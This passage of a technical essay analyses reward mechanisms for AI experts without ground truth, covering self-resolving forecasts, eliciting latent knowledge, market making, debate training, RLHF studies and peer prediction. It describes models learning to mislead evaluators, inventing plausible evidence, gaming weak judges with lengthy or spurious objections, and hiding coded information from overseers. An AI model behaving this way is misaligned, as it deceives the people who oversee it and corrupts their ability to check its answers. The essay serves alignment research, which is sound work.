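A bound that stops shrinking does not prove that lying pays, but a direct calculation does. Take the expert whose evidence moves its honest belief from 0.5 to 0.7, and suppose it claims 0.8, which is a credible belief in the bell-curve model. At α = 1, about 27% of the exaggeration survives in the expected final forecast even if the number of later experts is unlimited. The claim then earns 0.092 nats on average, and honesty earns 0.082. If all the overlap comes from one common source, seven later experts are enough to make the same claim unprofitable. (These figures assume that the lie does not confuse later experts about which of their own evidence is new.)

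A small gain from lying does not imply a small lie. Here the expert overstates its belief by ten percentage points for an extra payment of only about 0.01 nats, even though one could call the mechanism approximately honest because the gain is so small.

A principal could keep α low by recruiting experts who each have their own sources. But it would still need to estimate α to know how many later experts are enough, and it cannot do so from the forecasts alone.

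Another gap is that residual signals are independent only if the earlier rationales are true. In the earlier example of the survey and the invented interview, the second expert's report repeats the first expert's information instead of testing it. A proof of honesty must cover this case because it has to show what a liar would earn.

### Mistakes that models share

A rationale can reveal that two experts read the same document, but a shared mistake in reasoning is harder to notice. Suppose ten copies of a model draw the same conclusion from a document, and conclusions of this kind are right 70% of the time. If each copy presents its conclusion as separate evidence and the principal believes that it is, the principal's forecast rises from 0.5 to more than 0.999, when it should rise only to 0.7.

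The self-resolving payment makes this worse. The first copy, which moved the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7, earns 0.336 nats because the later copies confirm its answer. If one of them had pointed out that they were all making the same judgement, the forecast would have stayed at 0.7 and the first copy would have earned 0.082 nats. This is an inference from the payment formula, but there is published evidence that models often make the same mistakes.

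*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports results for 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with over 12,000 problems. All 37 models failed the same 160 problems. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same one of the nine wrong answers. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, only about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, so the results are better evidence that the models agree than that they are all wrong.

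Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was 97% for two related Llama models from Meta on one collection of tests, and 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so replacing weak experts with strong ones may provide less independent evidence than the principal expects.

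*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal benchmark, reports similar results. When several models failed a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole difference, since the vote also included weaker models.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the figure suggests that explanations could help. A vote counts answers and ignores the reasons for them, so a principal that could recognise the one sound argument among fourteen bad ones would do much better. But if the principal is a model that makes the same mistake as the fourteen models that were wrong, it will probably reject the sound argument, and the self-resolving payment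 will then penalise the expert who made it.

### A principal with a predictable bias

An expert that cannot influence the principal's last forecast does best by predicting it. If the principal is biased, that prediction differs from the expert's own belief.

Suppose the starting forecast is 0.5 and the expert believes the probability is 0.7 but expects the principal to end at 0.4 whatever anyone says. The table compares the expert's average payment under the self-resolving rule with its average when the outcome becomes known.

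| Report | Scored against the principal's final 0.4 | Scored against the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.172 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | −0.102 |

Scoring reports against the principal's belief instead of the outcome reverses their ranking. The honest expert would earn more by staying silent, and more still by telling the principal what the principal will end up believing anyway. In the deliberation version, the payment depends on the belief that the principal records after each report, so the example only works if the principal accepts a report at first and later drifts back to a belief of 0.4.

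The numbers are illustrative, but the rule behind them is in the 2023 paper. Economists described the same incentive much earlier. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, analysed firms that judge their workers subjectively. In the model, as summarised in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, an employee can work harder to estimate some number more accurately, and the boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the number, the boss can reward effort only by comparing the two estimates, which gives the employee a reason to agree with the boss. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. For a principal without ground truth, the equivalent is a flat fee, which removes the incentives both to flatter and to work.

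A principal can be useful without being accurate. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), Witkowski and colleagues showed in 2017 that a scoring rule still reflects accuracy if the stand-in for the truth is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out. According to the same paper, they recommended using the average of many forecasts, pushed towards 0 or 1, because in their data it was close to unbiased. The danger therefore comes from errors that the expert can predict, since random errors only add noise to the payments.

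Even a biased stand-in can work if the principal knows how often it errs. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct for known error rates. Suppose a judge says yes in 60% of the cases where the answer is yes and in 10% of the cases where it is no. An expert with a belief of 0.7 expects a yes verdict only 45% of the time, so without a correction it should report 0.45. Let *S*₁ be the gain in log score if the answer is yes and *S*₀ the gain if it is no. The corrected payment is

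- 1.8*S*₁ − 0.8*S*₀ after a yes verdict
- 1.2*S*₀ − 0.2*S*₁ after a no verdict.

With this correction, an expert who reports honestly earns 0.082 on average, the same as with a known outcome, and one who reports 0.45 loses 0.045 on average. However, the payments vary more. The honest expert gains 1.01 or loses 0.68, instead of gaining 0.34 or losing 0.51. These swings grow as the verdict becomes less informative, and no correction is possible if the judge says yes equally often whatever the true outcome.

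When the error rates are unknown, Liu and Chen estimate them by comparing many agents' reports on many tasks. Their method requires knowing which answer is more common overall, and it assumes that each agent's error rates are the same on every task and that the agents' observations are conditionally independent. If all the models share a mistake, they agree with one another, so the comparison makes them look more reliable than they are. A developer could instead measure the principal's error rates on questions with known answers, but the rates may be much higher on questions that nobody can check.

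### Predicting what the overseer will believe

This difference between easy and hard questions is central to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would lead to a picture of a safe diamond only because someone had tampered with the camera. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though the people watching the camera cannot see it.

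The developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on these cases. The direct translator reads the predictor's calculations and reports what they imply. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

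In the vault example, the human simulator and the truthful reporter get the same reward in training as long as people label every case correctly, and the worry is that training might happen to find the simulator. The self-resolving reward turns this tie into an advantage for the simulator. This is a short inference from the fact that the best report under that reward is the principal's expected final belief. Whenever the principal's errors are predictable, a model that predicts them gets more reward than a model that reports the truth.

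One solution Christiano and colleagues consider is to give the principal better help, such as having AI systems debate or breaking hard questions into easier ones. They argue that even if such methods work perfectly, the predictor may have learned things that people and their AI assistants could not discover with a similar amount of computing. A human simulator could then predict what the assisted human would conclude. The same objection applies to the deliberation mechanism, which also tries to improve the principal's belief by adding advisers. With better advisers, the principal is wrong on fewer questions, but on those questions the reward still favours the simulator.

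Developers could also penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have. A simulator's answers depend on what the camera will show, which the predictor calculates last, so developers could penalise reporters that rely on the predictor's final steps. Christiano and colleagues reply with the example of a robber who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the robber has secretly tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the robber has not yet decided whether to take it. A reporter penalised for relying on the final steps could therefore learn to answer "safe" as soon as people are bound to believe it.

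The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, then offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. One popular family of proposals resembles the deliberation mechanism because it rewards a reporter when its answers help another AI system do some task. However, answers can help without being true. A reporter could pass coded information to the other system through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions on which people have no opinion. Limiting the choice of words and requiring consistent answers would make this harder, but ARC found that a reporter could still hide information in details that people cannot check, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

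These arguments show that a method could fail in the worst case, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they want methods that keep working as models become more capable. A developer who accepts some risk may still find the same methods useful.

Later work has tried to extract a model's knowledge without relying on a judge's beliefs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studies models that answer as one of two characters who know different things. It investigates whether the truthful character's knowledge is still present in the model's internal activity when it answers as the untruthful one. If so, a developer might be able to read it there. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgements of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator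 would approve. It is unclear whether the model learns to report the truth or only to imitate a more careful human, since no judgement in its training came from an ideal evaluator.

### When the learner also sets the standard

The principal forms its belief from the experts' reports and then uses that belief to value them, so nothing outside this loop corrects a shared error. Lehmann makes a related criticism of an older design by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in which a market ends at a random time and pays out at the closing price. He calls such a market a bubble because the asset has no value apart from what traders will pay for it. A 2019 market correctly predicted 75% of replication outcomes, but Lehmann rejects it as evidence that the design works because its participants thought it was an ordinary prediction market.

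The mechanism of Srinivasan and colleagues is less arbitrary, because their theorem gives conditions under which honesty is an equilibrium. But adding up the experts' payments shows how little the formula itself has to do with the truth. If all the experts have the same scale, the starting forecast is *s* and the last one is *r*, the total is

*r* × ln(*r*/*s*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*)).

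The group's reward measures how far the principal's belief moved. If the principal starts with a probability of 0.5 for "yes", the group earns 0.368 nats whether the principal ends at 0.9 or 0.1, whichever answer is true. If the reward were instead scored against a known outcome, ending at 0.9 would earn the group 0.588 nats if the answer was yes and lose it 1.609 if the answer was no.

The total matters less when the experts are separate people with separate interests, but in training one model may play all of them, so each update changes every expert at once. The equilibrium theorem covers only one expert changing at a time, so it does not rule out an update that leads every copy to push the principal towards certainty. Giving each copy credit only for its own report reduces the problem, but the copies still share weights and will tend to learn the same tricks.

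The principal's own reasoning may also reinforce its initial belief. An ideal reasoner's current belief does not predict how that belief will change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have this property, using questions about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of research papers. A judge model estimated the belief each model expressed at the beginning and end of its reasoning, and the study measured how well the first belief predicted the change. Models widely tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, including when a model debated a copy of itself.

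A model could also show this pattern if its first answer was too cautious and it then corrected itself. But He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate where the pattern was stronger, which suggests that most of it is not this kind of correction.

For the self-resolving mechanism, this kind of drift would reverse the protection that later evidence provides, because the effect of an exaggerated report would grow over time instead of fading. Suppose the principal's belief stays at 0.5 on average if it starts there, and otherwise drifts away from 0.5 by an average of a fifth of the distance. An honest report that brings the belief to 0.7 then leads to an average final belief of 0.74. An exaggerated report that brings it to 0.9 leads to 0.98, so the gap between the two grows from 0.2 to 0.24.

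The principal's commitment to ignore unexplained reports also distorts the standard. When the outcome is known, ignoring a good hunch makes the forecast less accurate, but the other experts are still judged against the outcome. In the self-resolving version, the principal judges every earlier expert against its final belief, which deliberately leaves out the hunch.

### Correction, separate groups and trusted readers

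Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that later experts will correct misleading rationales. Whether those experts have a reason to do so depends on what they expect the principal to believe in the end. Suppose the forecast is at 0.9 because of a misleading rationale, and a later expert knows that 0.7 is right. If the expert corrects the forecast to 0.7 and the principal ends at 0.7, the expert earns 0.154. If the principal returns to 0.9, the expert loses 0.116. The expert gains from the correction only if it expects the principal to end below about 0.81. Later correction therefore works well when the principal will eventually recognise the lie, but fails when the principal is likely to keep believing it.

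Diverse experts make it more likely that someone will notice an error. For language models, diversity has to mean different errors and different evidence, which using different brands does not guarantee. A developer could choose models that rarely fail together on questions with known answers, or give each model different documents. Neither step helps if the principal favours the majority view regardless of the arguments.

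Using separate groups addresses manipulation more directly, but gives experts a reason to hedge towards the common prior. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a separate second market therefore still needs many independent clues, and that each market pools only half of the information. Separating the groups also doesn't correct errors that both had from the start. If the same type of model serves as principal in both groups, an expert can predict the other principal's bias as easily as its own principal's.

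The principal could also put trusted readers after the experts. If everyone knows that these readers will be honest and well informed, the experts have a reason to be honest too. Besides being honest, the readers need enough independent information to outweigh an earlier lie. If they see only the experts' rationales, a model can learn what will convince them, as it could with the people watching the vault camera. Readers are much harder to predict if they can go beyond the reports, for example by rerunning an analysis, checking a source or interviewing a witness the experts did not choose.

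## What happens when models are trained on a judge's belief

Developers often train models on the verdict of a judge, a person or model that decides whether an answer is good. This reward is close to the self-resolving reward, so experiments with it can show whether models learn to influence the judge's belief instead of answering the question.

### Market making

Srinivasan and colleagues describe Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) as perhaps the earlier proposal most similar in spirit to their own. Hubinger suggested training two models together, a forecaster (M in his notation) and an advocate (Adv). For a yes-or-no question, the training works as follows.

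1. The forecaster predicts what probability a human will give to "yes" at the end of the process.
2. The advocate writes an argument designed to move that prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The forecaster reads the argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions settle or the rounds run out.
4. The human reads all the arguments and states a probability.
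5. The forecaster's reward depends on how well it predicted the human's final probability, and the advocate's on how far each argument moved the forecaster's next prediction.

After training, the developer keeps the forecaster and discards the advocate.

Suppose a misleading argument would raise the human's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, and a good rebuttal would then lower it to 0.7. A forecaster with little training predicts 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.7, and the advocate earns 0.4 for the misleading argument and 0.2 for the rebuttal. A well-trained forecaster predicts 0.7 from the start because its prediction already accounts for the rebuttal. The misleading argument doesn't change that prediction, so the advocate earns nothing by making it. Hubinger hopes that training will end with a forecaster that predicts what the human would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

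The advocate earns money for any movement, while an expert in the deliberation mechanism earns it only for movement towards the outcome or the final belief. This makes market making easier to exploit. Suppose the advocate has two arguments for yes and two for no, each strong enough to move the prediction by 0.2, and the forecaster can't foresee them. The advocate can earn 0.8 by alternating between the two sides, although the arguments would cancel out and earn nothing if it presented them together. Hubinger therefore requires the advocate to be myopic, meaning it considers only the reward for its current argument. The deliberation mechanism does not need this condition as long as all payments use the same scale, because moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and back then earns zero.

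Hubinger acknowledges that the process could settle on a false belief if the human finds false arguments more convincing than true ones. Commenters on his post raised other problems, including that the process might never settle, since for any answer the human gives, there may be an argument that would change it.

Another commenter described a human who must estimate how many coins in a large collection show heads but can look at only one coin per argument. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 coins, 60 of them heads, and time for ten arguments. The human counts the heads seen and adds half the number of unseen coins. After ten randomly chosen coins, the estimate is about 51. The forecaster's best prediction is then 51, even if it has access to every coin and can compute the correct answer, 60. The human simulator problem arises again here, without any deception.

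Debate between two models may handle long questions better than market making. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters state the sum of each half, then split the half they disagree about and repeat. After about ten steps they reach a sum the judge can check. In market making, the human has no reason to trust the advocate's claim about half the list, so they would have to add the whole list themselves. Hubinger replied that the advocate could cite the forecaster's own answers to the smaller questions. The commenter objected that the human would then be relying on answers they can't check, and that two wrong answers could support each other. The deliberation mechanism has the same weakness as market making, since the principal must work out the right conclusion from the reports.

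Tests of market making have been limited. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that openly available models can play both roles, but did not implement the training. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) also used prompts instead of training. The same model played both forecaster and advocate on five sets of questions with known answers, with up to ten judgements per question, and the paper compared the last judgement with the first.

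Alibaba's Qwen models improved by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. The GPT and Llama models improved by 0.7 to 5 points on four of the five sets and got about one point worse on the fifth. One of OpenAI's open models got worse on four of the five. Some of the gains may come simply from giving the model more chances to think. Gho and colleagues assume that both players act in good faith, whereas Hubinger's proposal trains an advocate to become as good as possible at changing the prediction.

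### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common training method in which a reward model learns to imitate human ratings and then scores the outputs of the model being trained. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tests the danger more directly by measuring whether this method makes answers better or only more convincing.

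In their first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model predicted people's ratings of such arguments, and another predicted general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, a model of the same size wrote computer programs. The researchers had noticed that people usually check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available.

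They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. For the passages, they hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, they hired 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
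|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not getting careless.

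The passage model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the inventions were more plausible and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on tests that the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct outputs, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, had made the outputs more misleading.

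### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code behind the passage experiment. The code had cut each passage so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. In their reruns of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

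They corrected these problems in the version that used general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer version of Llama that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. That did not happen here, so the missing passages may not fully explain the original result.

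Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the other two settings, and they still consider the general risk plausible. Wen and colleagues defend the setup in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They compare a reward model without the passage to a person who has no time to check a long document, and say that many companies also have to shorten their training texts.

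The critique makes the 2024 figures poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally give the reward model the relevant text. But the missing passage makes the experiment more relevant to the deliberation mechanism. Srinivasan and colleagues assume, for convenience, that the supervisor has no evidence of its own and can read what the experts write but not their sources. The reward model was in the same position. Together, the two experiments suggest that the reward can improve accuracy when the judge can check an argument against the facts, but does little more than make arguments plausible when the judge can't.

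### One persuader or two

An opponent could supply some of the facts the judge lacks. In a debate, two models argue against each other and the judge decides who is right. In the one-sided alternative, often called consultancy, a single model defends its answer to the judge.

Studies of debate without training have had mixed results. According to the literature review in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), debate between humans did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in 2022 experiments, and a 2023 study found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. A 2024 paper led by Kenton found more mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

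This pattern is encouraging for the deliberation mechanism, whose experts also have evidence the principal has not seen. If the first speaker quotes a document selectively, a second speaker who has read it can quote what the first left out. When everyone has the same material, an opponent can help only by reasoning better than the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports tests of this second case, using five pairings on programming problems and visual puzzles, where the judge could see all the information. In three pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7–16 points. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Neither the judge's general ability nor how well the critic solved problems compared with how well it checked them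 predicted where debate would help.

The judge must also be willing to revise its belief for the right reasons. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the difference stated in its title. Its debaters were instructed to defend an assigned statement for three rounds without conceding, so the judge could not wait for one side to admit defeat. A small language model is the cheapest choice for a principal, but it may be the least able to benefit from a correction. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found that language model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

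### Training models to debate

In these comparisons, the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Training on verdicts gives debaters thousands of chances to find arguments that work on a particular judge, which could make an opponent either more useful or more misleading.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that stayed fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems, slightly more than the model being trained could solve at the start but less than it could solve after a little training.

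In the one-sided version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, which is a rough measure of the judge's belief. In the debate version, a critic wrote an objection before the judge voted. The solver received the share of votes in its favour and the critic received the rest, so if six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned to be both solver and critic. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

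With the one-sided reward, the average score kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less and less related to whether the answers were right. Wen and colleagues had described this pattern before. In this experiment the judge could see the whole problem, so the result is stronger evidence that training on a judge's belief can go wrong even when no text is missing, although the judge was a model and not a person.

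With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's reward alone and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain of two points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and could easily keep training past that point.

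The one-sided training failed sooner when the judge was weaker. In debate, an extra round in which the solver answered the critic made up for the weaker judge. Debate also did better than the one-sided reward with prompts intended to make the models misbehave.

The protection depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it in their experiments, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Even without an answer key, a developer would probably notice a critic that wins nearly every time. It is much harder to notice a solver that wins more often with wrong answers, because its wins look like progress.

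A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In that study, the model had almost mastered the easier problems before training, and the researchers restricted how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues point to such differences in setup, but their comparison does not show which one mattered.

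Mathematics is also a favourable subject for debate because a critic can point to one wrong step, which even a weak judge may be able to check. For a forecast or a safety assessment, the critic may only be able to offer a different interpretation of the same evidence. Since one model plays both roles, it may also fail to criticise mistakes it would make itself, as happens with other copies that share the same errors.

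### How persuasive current systems are

Human judges face increasingly persuasive models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main design, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation in which an AI system or a person argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again.

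The best human persuaders were 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

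Much of the AI systems' advantage came from the amount of text they wrote. They produced about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. After two four-hour sessions studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

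These results do not show that AI systems can persuade people of any claim. Policy questions have no agreed answer, so a change of opinion on them is neither a correction nor a mistake. The AI systems were also told to persuade by providing information, and a person who changes their mind because of accurate information has been well served. To learn whether false claims are as easy to defend as true ones, researchers would have to assign persuaders to both sides of questions with known answers.

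The findings suggest that a principal should not treat a change in its own belief as evidence that a rationale was good. Long replies full of specific claims persuade people, who have little time to check each one. Such a reply may be just as persuasive when some of its claims are false, as Wen and colleagues observed with invented evidence. Limiting length would help for the same reason as in the mathematics debates, although it only brings the AI down to the level of a very good human debater.

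### Whether later experts will correct the record

Srinivasan and colleagues expect later experts to correct misleading rationales. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a weak judge stayed reliable for longer when there was a second speaker, which supports part of this expectation. But the second speaker, a critic, had a different reward from an expert in the self-resolving mechanism.

That expert gains from a correction only if the principal goes on believing it. In the earlier example, an expert corrects a misleading forecast of 0.9 to 0.7, and the principal either stays at 0.7 or returns to 0.9. The expert gains on average only if the chance that the principal stays at 0.7 is above 43%. For comparison, Wen's evaluators rejected 30–35% of the wrong answers about passages after the model was trained. They had heard no objections, so a principal that hears one should do better, but it is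 not clear how much.

A debate critic does not have to make this calculation. If its objection lowers the judge's belief from 0.9 to 0.7, its expected reward rises from 0.1 to 0.3, whatever the principal might have believed later. But it earns the same reward for casting doubt on a correct answer, which helps to explain the spurious objections in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. The self-resolving payment at least discourages objections that the principal will later reject.

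The difference is larger if one model plays all the experts and is trained on their combined reward. That reward depends only on how far the principal's belief ends up from where it started, so correcting an overconfident forecast would lower the reward, and training would teach the model to leave the error alone. In a debate, the two players' rewards always add up to 1, so they can't gain by misleading the judge together.

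A developer could combine the two approaches by adding a critic to the deliberation and rewarding it separately for lowering the principal's confidence in the latest report. The experiments suggest giving the critic a word limit and access to evidence the principal lacks. The combination would still depend on the principal being able to tell sound objections from spurious ones, which weaker language models have not yet been shown to do reliably.

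## Scoring models against one another

Peer prediction rewards a participant according to how much its answer to a question helps to predict another participant's answer. It does not need the principal's belief, an answer key, or a judge who can recognise a good answer. It is the main alternative to the self-resolving mechanism as a source of reward without ground truth, and researchers have already used it to train language models.

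In the version of Qiu and colleagues, each score involves three models. The source is the participant whose answer earns the score, and the target is another participant who answered the same question. A separate model estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. Qiu and colleagues call this model the expert, but "predictor" is clearer here, because it holds no private evidence. The source's score is

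ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

This is the market scoring rule again, with the target's answer in place of the outcome.

Suppose a question is equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and the source and target have independent clues that are each right 70% of the time. Before reading anything, the predictor gives the target a 50% chance of saying yes. If the source says yes, the predictor raises that chance to 58%, because both clues are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. The source earns 0.148 if the target agrees and loses 0.174 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.013. If it reports the opposite of its clue, it loses 0.039 on average. A source whose clue is right 90% of the time would earn 0.052 on average with the same target.

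Paying for agreement would not have this effect. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) gives the example of a restaurant that satisfies somewhere between 40% and 80% of its customers. A dissatisfied customer should still think there is a 57% chance that the next one will be satisfied, so a customer paid for agreement would hide the complaint. Peer prediction instead treats a complaint as a forecast that the next customer has a 57% chance of being satisfied, and a favourable review as a forecast of 62%, and pays for the forecast's accuracy. The dissatisfied customer then expects to earn slightly more by complaining.

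### Two theorems about honesty

Qiu and colleagues prove two results. In both, each participant privately has its own answer and can either report it or distort it.

Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and predictors share a prior, meaning that they agree on how the answers are correlated, such as how often one model says yes when another does. If so, it is an equilibrium for all participants to report their own answers and all predictors to state their true probabilities. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much two answers reveal about each other. An honest source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and distorting an answer or leaving part of it out can lower this quantity but not raise it.

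Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior, and Qiu and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic. Theorem 2 replaces it with a weaker one. The priors may differ as long as they are independent draws from one population and the differences between them have a limit. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, in the sense that no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying, if the numbers of participants and predictors are both at least

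(16*B*/ε) × ln(*B*/ε + |*A*|/δ).

Here |*A*| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. *B* is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly two participants' answers can be associated and one on how far two agents can disagree about the probability of an answer.

With *B* = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the theorem requires 720 participants and 720 predictors. If the answers can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, it requires more than 700,000 of each, even with the same *B*. (A passage in the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε. If ε² is correct, the numbers would be several times larger.) The main training experiment had four participants and one predictor, so this guarantee cannot explain its success.

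### Restoring a model's truthfulness

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. The questions had known answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only predictor was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about 60 times fewer than each participant.

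The researchers first damaged a Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the preferred one. Each of the 120,000 pairs contained one answer with a high peer prediction score and one with a low score. This restored most of the model's lost accuracy. Pairs chosen by a model judge worked less well, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times the size of the predictor.

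A model too weak to answer most of the questions still supplied a useful reward. But the experiment restored a model that had answered better before, and the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that peer prediction can teach a model to answer questions it could not answer before.

Qiu and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the reward withstands optimisation. The test was fairly mild, because they trained the model on a fixed collection of scored answers. The model could not try new answers on the predictor and learn which ones it overrated, whereas the solver in the mathematics debates did this with its judge. Three of the four participants were also honest, so an honest answer usually had honest answers to predict.

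### Why a weaker predictor can do better

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones. They instructed copies of the same model to be either honest or deceptive, and varied the size of the predictor. Peer prediction improved as the participants became larger relative to the predictor, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger. Model judges failed at much smaller differences in size.

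They explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A capable juror can work out the target's answer alone, so the source's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror relies on the testimony, so an honest source helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm.

The researchers also measured how well the scores identify correct answers, which matters more for training. The table shows the correlation between score and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The middle column shows a simpler alternative, the consistency method, which rewards answers for fitting with other answers.

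| Parameters in the scoring model | Peer prediction | Consistency | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
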